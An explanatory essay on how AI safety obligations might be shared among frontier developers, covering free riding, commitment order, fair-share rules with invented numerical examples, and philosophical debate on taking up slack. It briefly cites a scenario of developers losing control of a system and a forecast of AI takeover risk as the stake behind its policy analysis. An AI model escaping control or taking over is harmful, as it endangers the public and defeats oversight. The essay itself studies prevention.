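# How AI safety obligations are divided among developers who commit at different times

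## The shared burden and why the order of commitment matters

Dividing AI safety obligations means deciding how much each developer of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should give up to reduce a danger that all of them create. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable systems. Any of them could cause a catastrophe, for instance by losing control of a system that can break into other computers, and no company can remove the danger just by being careful itself. A risk that any one developer can cause and all would suffer is a shared hazard, and what a developer gives up to reduce it is that developer's burden. States face the same question when they decide whether to slow or regulate the developers on their territory.

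Developers rarely take on safety obligations at the same time. An early committer binds itself before it sees what the others have promised, and the others can then decide how to respond. Because developers have not all agreed on their shares in advance, the first promise changes what the others stand to gain from making their own. With such an agreement, the order would hardly matter.

### Why safety is partly a public good

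Economists call something a public good when its provider cannot keep anyone from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Street lighting is the usual example. A lower risk of AI catastrophe fits the definition well. If one developer spends a year making sure that it cannot lose control of its model, its rivals are safer too, even though they did none of the work. Each developer therefore has a reason to leave the work to the others, which is called free riding.

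*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) contains a simple version of the problem. In a game with n players, each unit that a player contributes returns λ units to every player, where λ is between 1/n and 1. With four players and a λ of 0.5, a player who contributes one unit gets only half a unit back. But the group gains, because all four players get half a unit, for a total of two. The players would do best as a group if everyone contributed the maximum, but each does best individually by contributing nothing.

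Two papers apply this logic to AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a "classic free-rider problem" among frontier developers. One firm's carelessness could devastate the industry, but its competitors would bear most of the harm, so a purely self-interested firm takes too little care. Gan (2026) looks at speed instead of care in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A lab that goes faster keeps the benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the risk its speed adds.

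Some spending on safety pays for itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models competing firms, such as travel agencies, that run chatbots on another company's AI model. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, so it will spend money on a safer model without any agreement among rivals. This incentive works for harms that are small and easy to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it weakens when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It weakens further for catastrophes, since no company can pay damages beyond what it owns.

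A developer would also suffer from a catastrophe it caused, and this can be reason enough to hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that share a risk of disaster. They mainly analyse outcomes in which each firm reacts only to where the two currently stand. Among these, racing (developing at full speed) is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing (holding capabilities back so that safety can keep up) is the only one when the risk is high. In between, either can happen. The strength of the tendency to free ride therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is.

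### The collective action problem

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers then at OpenAI, is an early full statement of the argument that careful AI development needs cooperation. It assumes that coming first is worth more than coming second. A company that cuts its spending on safety can move faster and improve its expected place in the race. That lowers the expected places of the others, so they cut too. They all end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous systems. This is a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by defecting, given what it expects of the others. Cooperating here means only keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, so the companies can still compete over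 everything else.

Askell and colleagues put the choice into an inequality. Let p be the probability, in one company's eyes, that its rival will cooperate. Let a be the company's payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects against a cooperating rival, and d if both defect. It pays to cooperate when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Cooperation becomes more attractive with more trust (a higher p), a larger shared gain (a), a smaller loss from being the only one to cooperate (a higher b), a smaller gain from exploiting the other (a lower c), and a worse outcome when both defect (a lower d). If c is larger than a and d is larger than b, as in the standard prisoner's dilemma, no value of p makes cooperation the better choice in a single round. Somebody then has to change the payoffs, or the companies have to face the choice repeatedly.

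The order of commitment affects cooperation through trust. When companies move in turn, the first mover's choice depends on how likely its rival is to cooperate if the first mover cooperates, and how likely the rival is to refuse if the first mover refuses. A company that expects the same behaviour from its rival either way gains nothing by leading. The exception, which the paper covers only in its footnotes, is that in some games each side does best by doing the opposite of the other. In those games, more trust makes a player less willing to cooperate.

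The assumption about coming first is open to doubt. Askell and colleagues say that late entrants often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to become clear. They also point out that drug companies race to market without a collapse in safety, most plausibly because regulation and liability have raised minimum safety standards. People inside the AI companies do seem to believe that they are in the bad case. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is evidence about beliefs rather than payoffs, but it still bears on p, which measures beliefs about rivals.

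### What the burden consists of

Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that an AI company uses, is the plainest burden. Gan divides a lab's compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. The shares must add up to one, so more for safety means less for the next model or for paying customers. Assigning staff involves the same trade-off. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 further employees on the way.

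Delay is the burden that most directly weakens a developer's competitive position. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities). He called this "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, though the actual loss is somewhat less because smaller research runs continued during the delay.

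Outside evaluation takes comparatively little time or compute, but it requires a developer to give up some secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The blogger thezvi observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have stopped short of full access, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to hide. Outside evaluation weakens a developer's competitive position only if its secrets reach a rival.

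Security work burdens a developer, but its benefits to that developer offset much of the burden. Isolating computing clusters and repairing thousands of internal vulnerabilities take money and engineers' time, and can slow research. These measures also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. Anyone who stole the weights would gain the developer's lead along with them.

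That leaves revenue lost on products that a developer holds back or declines to build. When customers go to competitors instead, the developer also loses market position. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the blog Tech Trenches, a harsh critic of Anthropic, quotes the company's share prospectus: safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". On this point, a prospectus is better evidence than an essay because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

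A developer loses position by delaying only if its rivals delay less. If every developer delays by six weeks, none of them falls behind the others, whereas engineers and chips cost the same however many rivals also pay for them. Delay is therefore the burden a developer has most reason to refuse when it would be acting alone, and least reason to refuse when its rivals accept it too.

### Three ways to promise

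A unilateral commitment holds regardless of what other developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), for example, Amodei writes that Anthropic "voluntarily and unilaterally committed" to embedded evaluators. A conditional commitment changes in size or duration depending on what the others do. Tech Trenches recalls an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it as "a pledge that never has to be kept", since some rival will always refuse. One rule in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* sets a less strict condition, which is to match the average contribution of the others, rounded down, so that free riders get nothing and full contributors get a full contribution in return.

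A common rule is a single requirement that binds every developer at once. The same measure can be adopted as a unilateral commitment or imposed as a common rule. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve its successors, which is a unilateral commitment. Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days, which would be a common rule.

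Amodei's reason for committing first is what he calls a Race to the Top. In his account, recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then adopt it. If he is right, one developer's early commitment leads others to follow, and free riding is weaker than the theory implies. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he concedes a tension, since the method works best for the leading company but staying in the lead speeds up the field.

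According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), the leading companies had made such promises one after another by early December 2026, with OpenAI matching Anthropic's offer on evaluators the same day. No US federal law bound them to a common pace. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but it is voluntary, and Gan notes that it sets no penalties and does not address how fast labs develop. The deadlines that its signatories accepted on December 3 concern auditors, internal controls and board reviews, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Congress had bills before it, including one to pause advanced development until a federal agency exists. A mid-November overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026),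 treats them all as proposals. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on audits and incident reports, was still being reworked when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) compiled their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### An example with two developers

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose developers A and B can each buy units of safety at a cost of 1 per unit. A unit might be a batch of safety research, and each one protects both developers, whoever pays for it. If they buy G units in total, A gains 6 ln G and B gains 4 ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit adds a smaller gain because the first units deal with glaring dangers and later ones with smaller dangers. A gains more than B, perhaps because A has a larger business to lose.

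Each developer buys safety until a little more is worth no more than its price, which is 1 per unit. When the total is G, a little more safety is worth 6/G per unit to A, so A alone would stop at 6 units. It is worth 4/G to B, so B alone would stop at 4. For the pair together it is worth the sum, 10/G, so the joint optimum is 10 units.

| Total units (G) | Worth of a further unit to A | To B | To both | Joint gain after costs |
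| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 9.86 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 11.92 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 13.03 |

If A and B choose at the same time, without seeing what the other does, the only pair of choices that neither would want to change is A buying 6 units and B buying none. If A instead bought its 6 and B its 4, the last of the 10 units would be worth only 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B. Either could save 1 by dropping it, so both would want to cut back. A would stop cutting once the total fell to 6. The last unit would then be worth about 0.67 to B, still less than it costs, so B would keep cutting and A would buy more to hold the total at 6, until B bought nothing.

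A's net gain is then 6 ln 6 − 6, or 4.75. B pays nothing, so its net gain is 4 ln 6, or 7.17. The developer that values safety more ends up worse off than its rival, and neither buys four more units that would be worthwhile for the two together, at a joint loss of about 1.1. Free riding is milder here than in the game with λ, where nobody contributes, because A's first units are worth more to A than they cost. Trust does not help, because the surer B is that A will pay, the less reason B has to pay.

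The example understates A's burden because it leaves out competition, so A loses no customers and no lead by contributing. If the units were weeks of delay, A would lose ground to its competitors on top of the delay itself.

To get from 6 units to 10, the two developers would first have to agree on what share of the ten each should contribute. A would need some idea of how B would respond to its promise, because a developer that moves first may be able to leave the burden to the other. They could divide the units into stages, so that neither contributes everything before the other has begun, or A could make its promise conditional and reduce it if B does nothing. They would also need terms for a developer C that joins after both have contributed. Someone would also have to verify that the units exist, which is hard. Tech Trenches points out that, in the case of Anthropic's six weeks, nobody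 outside the company ever saw the original start date.

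## Deciding what each developer's fair share is

Ten units of safety would be best for A and B together, but this doesn't determine how much each should pay. People who share a cost usually divide it in one of five ways: equally, as the same percentage of something each owns or earns, by the risk each creates, by what each can afford, or by what each gains. There is a good argument for each method, but they lead to very different payments.

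### Five rules applied to three developers

Suppose three developers must together spend $12 billion a year on safety. The Incumbent earns the most. The Challenger takes more risks and is growing faster, so investors already value it as highly as the Incumbent. The Start-up earns only enough to cover its running costs.

| | Incumbent | Challenger | Start-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue per year | $60bn | $30bn | $10bn |
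| Money left after running costs | $16bn | $4bn | $0 |
| Compute, in chips | 500,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of causing a catastrophe this year | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Market value | $450bn | $450bn | $100bn |

If they pay equal amounts, each owes $4 billion. The argument for equal payments is that a shared hazard puts all three in the same position. Developers also don't have to disclose their finances. Equal amounts make sense for some obligations, such as a waiting period between models, but they work badly for money. Here, each developer would owe the same $4 billion, which is 40% of the Start-up's revenue and less than 7% of the Incumbent's. A large developer might support the rule because it would drive small rivals out.

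If every developer gives up the same fraction of its compute, they all keep roughly the places they had, so none has to fear falling behind. A uniform compute rule also has a political advantage. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI development, argues that a government cannot use such a rule to punish a company it dislikes. A company could still bribe officials to overlook a breach, but outsiders would detect that more easily than a biased judgement about how dangerous the company is.

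It is hard for developers to agree on what to take a proportion of. The Incumbent owes $7.2 billion and the Challenger $3.6 billion if they use revenue, compared with $6 billion and $4.8 billion if they use compute. They also have to choose a date to measure from, and a late date can penalise a developer that cut back early. Taking an equal proportion from each developer also doesn't account for danger. The Challenger pays less than the Incumbent under both measures, although it is two and a half times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

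Dividing the cost by risk treats developers like polluters who pay for the harm they may do. The Challenger creates half of the risk, so it owes $6 billion. The strongest argument for this rule is that a developer can reduce its bill by becoming safer. Similarly, the AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be the best form of regulation because companies would then gain by choosing a safer method even if it was ten times less efficient.

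But outside assessors would have to use their judgement to measure the risk, because no developer has a record of past catastrophes to count. The AI Futures Project expects companies to put pressure on those assessors, and it warns that a malicious government could misuse them. Dividing a fixed total also means that when one developer reduces its risk, the others owe more. If the Challenger cuts its risk to 0.2% and the total bill stays at $12 billion, its own share drops to $3.4 billion. The Incumbent's share then rises from $2.4 billion to $3.4 billion and the Start-up's from $3.6 billion to $5.1 billion, even though neither has become any more dangerous. A fixed charge of $1.2 billion for each tenth of a percentage point of risk would prevent this, but it would raise less money as the developers get safer.

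Ability is the natural standard for dividing responsibility in emergencies. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley 2023) describes three drowning children and two swimmers, one of whom can save two children as easily as the other can save one. Other things being equal, the stronger swimmer should save two. If the three developers measure ability by the money each has left after running costs, the Incumbent owes $9.6 billion, the Challenger owes $2.4 billion and the Start-up owes nothing. The two paying developers then each give up 60% of the money they have left.

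But a developer can avoid having spare money by putting all its income into growing faster, so it pays least while racing hardest. The Start-up here pays nothing and creates 30% of the risk. Finley's swimmers differ in skill rather than wealth, and skill may be the better measure for some of the work. The developer with the best safety researchers would do the research, and the others would help pay for it.

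The remaining option, division by benefit, has the advantage that each developer pays in proportion to what the protection is worth to it. In the running example, the last of the ten units is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, so A pays 60% of the bill and B pays 40%. If market value is a rough measure of what each developer would lose in a catastrophe, the Incumbent and the Challenger owe $5.4 billion each and the Start-up owes $1.2 billion. But developers have an incentive to understate what they stand to lose. Most of the benefit also goes to the public, so a strict division by benefit would send most of the bill to taxpayers, who would be paying developers not to endanger them.

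| Rule | Incumbent ($bn) | Challenger ($bn) | Start-up ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal amounts | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Equal proportion of revenue | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Equal proportion of compute | 6.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Risk created | 2.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Ability to pay | 9.6 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Benefit received | 5.4 | 5.4 | 1.2 |

The Incumbent would pay four times as much if costs were divided by ability to pay as it would if they were divided by risk created. It will therefore favour dividing them by risk, and the other two developers will favour dividing them by ability to pay. Each can defend its preference with a principle that many people accept, so an appeal to fairness is unlikely to settle the argument. A vote would not settle it either, because the Incumbent would lose two to one and could refuse to pay.

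Developers can use different rules for different obligations. An equal standard makes sense for security and waiting periods, since a small developer with poor security can do as much damage as a large one. If every developer can use the results of safety research, it matters little who does it, so the richest or most skilled developers can do most of the work. A charge on risk would be useful for the danger that remains, but only once assessors can measure that danger well enough for developers to trust the amount they are charged.

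### Proposals with numbers in them

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, as the news site The Decoder reported at the time. The journal *Science* published a later version in May 2024. The press release in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* shortened the request to a third of "their budgets", which would be a far larger sum for a company with large sales and running costs. The 2023 proposal set the same minimum proportion for each company and had public funders share the burden.

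The proposals of 2026 measure each developer's share in compute instead of money. The AI Futures Project suggests that every frontier company should use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. For comparison, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that an unregulated developer uses 45% of its compute for customers, 5% for safety research and 50% for capability research.

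On those figures, a developer that obeyed the floors would have more compute for paying customers than before, so it would lose research speed rather than sales. Its capability research would lose nine-tenths of its compute but slow by less than that. If quadrupling the compute doubles the speed, as in an illustration Gan uses, a tenfold cut reduces the speed to a little under a third. The cut would be smaller in practice, because safety research also produces some insights that make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that these are worth another 5% of compute.

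Publication makes it possible to check the safety floor. An auditor would struggle to classify a given experiment as safety or capability research, and much research is both. If a company has to publish its code and results, it has little reason to cheat, since it would be funding capability research that benefits its competitors. However, the company may keep its best methods out of the experiments it has to publish, which makes the safety research less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions, and it would start the floor at about 5%, so that little is lost even if companies spend it all on capabilities. Companies could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety groups.

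The same proposals would limit each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe to 1% per month. The AI Futures Project bases this number on a guess that going at full speed would carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. It then divides the remaining risk among three companies. An equal allowance for each company is fair in one sense, but the total risk depends on how many companies there are. Three companies at the limit create a risk of about 3% a month, and six create about 6%. To keep the total fixed, a regulator would have to shrink every company's allowance whenever a new company arrived.

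A compute floor has the opposite weakness. It fixes how much effort a developer puts into safety, but nobody knows how much safety that effort will produce. In one scenario that Gan describes, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous for a limit close to 1% a month if nobody had done any safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even with all of a developer's compute. The scenario's numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger. Whatever the exact numbers, requiring every developer to devote a quarter of its compute to safety may divide the work fairly and still not be enough.

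Customers would also bear part of the burden. Gan examines a policy in which a developer first does only safety research, then catches up on capabilities while using any spare compute for more safety research. Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

### When the other side refuses a fair share

In the earlier example, developers A and B would do best with 10 units in total but will buy only 6 if they cannot agree. An equal split is 5 units each, and a split by benefit is 6 for A and 4 for B. Most people would probably call one of these splits fair, but B would turn down both.

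| Division | A pays | B pays | A's net gain | B's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement (6 units) | 6.00 | 0.00 | 4.75 | 7.17 |
| Equal amounts | 5.00 | 5.00 | 8.82 | 4.21 |
| By benefit | 6.00 | 4.00 | 7.82 | 5.21 |
| Middle of the bargaining range | 8.51 | 1.49 | 5.30 | 7.72 |

With 10 units instead of 6, B's gain before costs rises from 7.17 to 9.21, so B comes out ahead only if it pays less than 2.04 and A pays more than 7.96. A, paying a, gains from the agreement only if 6 ln 10 − a is greater than 6 ln 6 − 6, which means a must be below 9.06. The bargaining range, where both would sign, is therefore between 7.96 and 9.06, so A has to pay at least about 80% of the cost while receiving 60% of the benefit.

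B can get this result without making threats, just by continuing to do what it already does. The range depends entirely on what happens if the talks fail, and it moves if one developer can commit before the other. A government can also move it by fining a developer that refuses. If B faced a fine of 2, its net gain without an agreement would fall to 5.17, and it would prefer to pay its 4 units and keep 5.21. A fair division may therefore need an outsider who can penalize refusal.

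An agreement can also be designed to prevent free riding. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a promise by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits that AI may bring them. This is a form of payment by ability, but a developer pays only after it has made such profits. The promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a developer that refuses cannot free ride on the others.

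In the model of Bova and colleagues, each developer can trade safety for speed, and the winner's safety is the chance that a disaster does not happen. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale and every developer thinks a rival's victory is 80% as bad as a disaster, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If every developer also promises half of the prize to good causes, and values a dollar given away at 60 cents, losing the race becomes less bad. The leader can then be more careful, and it raises its safety level to 0.40. Its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.32, and the loser's rises from 0.05 to 0.16. The inputs here are invented, but the results follow the model's formulas. Bova and colleagues also find that developers have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. They acknowledge a weak point in the scheme, which is that a company with that much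 money and power might not keep its promise.

### What a developer owes when others fall short

Suppose A and B do agree to contribute 6 and 4 units, but B then contributes nothing. The missing 4 units are slack, the part of a shared burden left over when some parties fall short. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether those who did their part must take up the slack, mostly using examples about rescue and poverty.

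The best-known argument that developers need not make up for what others fail to do comes from Murphy (2000). In his view, the duty to help others belongs to everybody together, and each person owes only the share they would owe if everybody complied. He calls this the compliance condition. Under this condition, A owes 6 units whatever B does. A would buy 6 units anyway for its own protection, so the duty requires nothing extra. If the agreed split had been equal, A would owe only 5 units, which is less than it would choose to buy.

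Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, raises an objection to the view that nobody ever owes more than a fair share. Jane and John come across two drowning children, and each could easily save one, but John walks away. On this view, Jane may save one child and leave the other, which most people find impossible to accept. Horton reads Murphy as accepting it. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, read Murphy more generously and suggest that he may exempt some special emergencies, though not recurring ones. A hazard that returns with every new generation of AI models looks like a recurring emergency, so this exemption would probably not help the people threatened by the hazard.

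Horton still treats fairness as relevant. Murphy had denied that taking up slack is unfair in the ordinary sense, because the demand is the same for everybody. Horton answers with the example of a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month of extra work and then demands a second month. Even if the warden does this to every prisoner, he treats each of them unfairly. The unfairness to Jane is also real, but it is small compared with a child's life. On this account, the objection to taking up slack gets stronger as the extra burden grows, and it may be decisive when the burden is large enough.

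This seems the most useful standard for a shared hazard, because it focuses on how large the gains and losses are. If A provides B's 4 units as well as its own 6, A's net gain falls from 4.75 to 3.82 and B's rises from 7.17 to 9.21. A has good reason to object to losing 0.93 so that B, the defaulter, can gain 2.04. But the example leaves out the public, who are in the position of the drowning children. If safety is worth 10 ln G to the public, the 4 extra units are worth 5.1 to them, and A's objection looks much weaker. It would become stronger again if providing those units delayed A by months and might put it out of business.

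Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, considers cases closer to AI, including fishing quotas and national targets for greenhouse gas emissions, in which each country knows its share. He also holds that justice does not require the others to do more, but for a different reason. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain it, somebody who refuses to help is a moral agent, unlike a fallen tree that blocks the way to the water, so the responsibility stays with him instead of passing to whoever is left. Miller still thinks the others may have humanitarian reasons to step in. For AI, his view suggests that a regulator who finds B in default should act against B before asking more of A. The usual reply is that a wrongdoer's responsibility does not excuse bystanders. If someone pushes a child into a pond, a passer-by cannot leave the child there because the rescue is the culprit's job.

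Anja Karnein accepts much of what Murphy and Miller say but rejects their conclusion. Finley is inclined to agree with her that the unfairness of taking up slack does not weaken the duty to do it. The unfairness counts against those who left the slack, for instance when people decide what compensation they owe. A would have to protect the public first and could then seek compensation from B. Finley adds that B wrongs both the people it failed to protect and A, to whom it shifted its burden.

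When several parties fail to do their share, each may claim that doing its own share would have made no difference. Finley imagines six drowning children and three swimmers, each of whom can save two children easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three, and the other two save nobody. Each idle swimmer can say that he added nothing to anyone's burden, because if he had helped, he and the active swimmer would still have saved three each. Finley replies that each idle swimmer's inaction still contributed to the extra burden, just as every vote for a winning candidate contributes to the victory even when no single vote decides it. By the same reasoning, developers who all stay out of an agreement could not excuse themselves by citing one another's absence.

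A duty to take up slack may also encourage people to shirk. The philosopher L. J. Cohen worried that anyone tempted to shirk would feel safe doing so, because more conscientious people would make up the difference. B behaves exactly this way, paying nothing because it knows that A will pay. Finley answers that B still does wrong, but admits that this does not settle whether B will be tempted. Someone designing an agreement has to care more about that temptation than about B's guilt.

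One of Finley's real cases suggests that taking up slack is also hard to sustain. After more than 300 migrants died when a ship sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa in 2013, Italy began a naval operation that is credited with rescuing about 200,000 people within a year. Because of the cost, Italy asked the rest of the European Union for help. The European operation that replaced Italy's focused mainly on border control, and people continued to drown.

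Cullity (2023) argues in *Participatory Moral Reasons* that when other people are doing something worthwhile together, you have a moral reason to join in, though not always a duty. He applies the idea to climate change and pandemics. If he is right, once a group of developers has begun to share the burden, a developer that has not yet contributed has a stronger moral reason to do so, even though it has less to gain because the others have already dealt with the worst dangers.

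The order in which developers commit creates a further problem for fixed shares. Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe adults who arrive at a pond one after another, about twenty seconds apart. If each adult owes a fixed fraction of the work, someone has to choose when to count the adults, and any choice is arbitrary. They suggest dividing the work again whenever someone leaves. If ten adults face ten drowning children and five of the adults walk away, the other five owe two rescues each. Applied to A and B, this method would leave A owing all 10 units, so it needs a limit on how much anyone can owe. *The limits of nonideal duties*, a partial defence of Murphy, objects that those who favour taking up slack tend not to provide such a limit. But in *The weight of fairness*, Bajaj (2019) says that refusing to take up any slack would often show callous disregard for people in dire need.

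All these arguments concern cases in which one party can do another's share. Kugelberg and Stemplowska set aside the case in which it takes all ten adults to save even one child. AI developers face both kinds of case. A can do safety research for B, provided B uses the results, but A cannot guard B's data centres or slow B's training runs.

For this part of the hazard, it makes surprisingly little difference which philosopher is right. The risks from the Incumbent, the Challenger and the Start-up add up to about 1% a year. If each owes a halving of its own risk and all three comply, the total falls to 0.5%. If only the Incumbent complies, the total is 0.9%, and Murphy would ask nothing more of it. If the Incumbent takes up as much slack as it can and somehow removes its own risk altogether, the total is still 0.8%, which makes up only a quarter of the reduction the others failed to make.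 To do better, it would have to make the other two safer, by giving them its safety methods, paying for their security or pressing the government for a common rule.

The Incumbent's own halving is still worthwhile because it removes a tenth of the hazard. But if its share consists of delay and its customers move to the Challenger, the Challenger will have more money to spend on riskier models, and the total hazard could rise. A duty to protect people gives no reason to make a sacrifice that puts them in more danger. A developer that fears this outcome can make its promise depend on what its rivals do.

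## Predicting how later contributors respond to the first one

When one developer takes on a burden early, the others may do less because part of the work is already done, which economists call crowding out. They may instead do more than they otherwise would have, which is called crowding in. A developer considering promising first needs to know which to expect. If its promise crowds out other contributions, it will take on more of the burden without making anybody much safer.

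### Promising little and leaving the cost to others

In 1994, the economist Hal Varian compared two people paying for a public good at the same time with two paying one after the other. He assumed that one person's contribution does the same job as the other's, which is also true of the units that A and B buy. *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) sets out his model and tests it. In the model, paying in turn never raises the total. It lowers the total when the person who values the good more goes first, unless that person values it far more.

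The first mover can promise very little and rely on the second to contribute. Suppose A goes first and cannot change its promise later. B sees the promise and raises the total to 4 units, the most it would contribute alone. Up to that level, each unit A promises replaces one that B would have contributed.

| A promises | B adds | Total | A's net gain | B's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
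| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8.32 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6.32 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4.32 | 5.55 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 4.75 | 7.17 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.82 | 9.21 |

A does best by promising nothing. B then buys 4 units, whereas the two would have bought 6 in total if they had chosen at the same time. A's net gain rises from 4.75 to 8.32, but B's falls from 7.17 to 1.55, so their combined net gain falls by about 2.1.

If B goes first, it also promises nothing, and A contributes 6 units. The outcome is the same when they choose simultaneously, so the order does harm only when A goes first. The order matters more to B, which would give up as much as 5.62 to go first, than to A, which would give up only 3.57. Someone who can choose the order should therefore ask the developer that gains least from safety to declare its contribution first.

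With gains of this logarithmic form, A would instead prefer to pay for everything itself if it valued safety more than about 2.7 times as much as B does. For instance, if A gained 12 ln G, leaving B to buy 4 units would be worth 16.6 to A, while buying 12 units itself would be worth 17.8 after costs. Developers that value safety about equally are therefore the most tempted to promise nothing, since each can count on the others to buy nearly as much as it would have bought itself.

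The order of moves also changes which shares A and B can agree on. If they would choose simultaneously after failed talks, A has to offer to contribute between 7.96 and 9.06 of the ten units. If A could commit first after failed talks, it will agree to contribute at most 5.50, because it can get a payoff of 8.32 without an agreement. B will accept any division in which A contributes at least 2.33. An equal split, which B would have refused before, is now acceptable to both. A split by benefit, with 6 units for A and 4 for B, would give A a payoff of only 7.82, so A would refuse it. These changes come from A's power to commit to doing nothing, since the cost of safety and its value to each developer are the same as before.

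### Whether a promise to do little is believable

A's strategy works only if B believes that A will never add anything. Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, points out that Varian's result requires a first contributor who can commit to giving only once. If A can contribute again later, B can buy nothing and wait. A will then buy the 6 units it wants for its own protection, so the total returns to 6. Vesterlund doubts that a charity would ever turn away a second gift, and a regulator seems equally unlikely to forbid a developer to buy more safety.

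But a developer can make it expensive for itself to do more later. It could rent out its spare chips on multi-year contracts, dismiss the researchers who would have done the safety work, or sign an agreement with investors that sets a low cap on safety spending. B should take steps like these more seriously than an announcement that A has done its share, because A can easily reverse an announcement.

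The strategy is also a gamble if A doesn't know how much B cares about safety. Suppose B might buy only 1 unit instead of 4. If A has committed to nothing and B buys 1 unit, A's gain is 6 ln 1, which is zero. A could have guaranteed a gain of 4.75 by buying 6 units. So committing to nothing is better on average only if A thinks there is at least a 57% chance that B will buy 4 units. For a hazard that could destroy the company, A might want to be much surer than that.

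### When B's effort is worth more after A's

Varian's assumption that contributions can replace each other fits some safety work well. If A publishes a method for detecting deception in AI models, B doesn't have to invent one. But other measures achieve little unless both developers take them.

Suppose companies A and B have models that would be equally dangerous if stolen. Thieves will target whichever company is easier to rob, so this is a weakest-link problem, in which the protection of both depends on the lower of their two security levels. Say A gains 6 ln m and B gains 4 ln m, where m is the lower level, and each pays 1 per unit of its own security. If both are at level 1, neither gains by moving to level 2 alone, because thieves would rob the other. They can remain at level 1, each with a net loss of 1, even though both would be better off at level 4.

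A can get both developers out of this situation by committing first. If A buys 4 units of security, B does best by also buying 4, which gives A a net gain of 4.32 and B a net gain of 1.55. A has no reason to commit to a low level here, because B would match that too. But A should also avoid going far ahead of B. A fifth unit would be worth only 0.89 to B, less than it costs, so B would stay at 4. If both bought a fifth unit, it would be worth 1.34 to A, so A could pay B the 0.11 shortfall and still gain.

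Some projects are useless until contributors have covered a large fixed cost. Vesterlund describes a 1998 model by James Andreoni in which donors may fail to fund such a project simply because each expects the others to give nothing. A large early gift can solve this problem. Suppose a shared testing centre costs 8 and is worth 6 to A and 5 to B, so neither would build it alone. If A first puts down 4, B gains by paying the other 4. A could also put down just over 3 and leave B more than half of the bill, because B would rather pay almost 5 than go without the centre.

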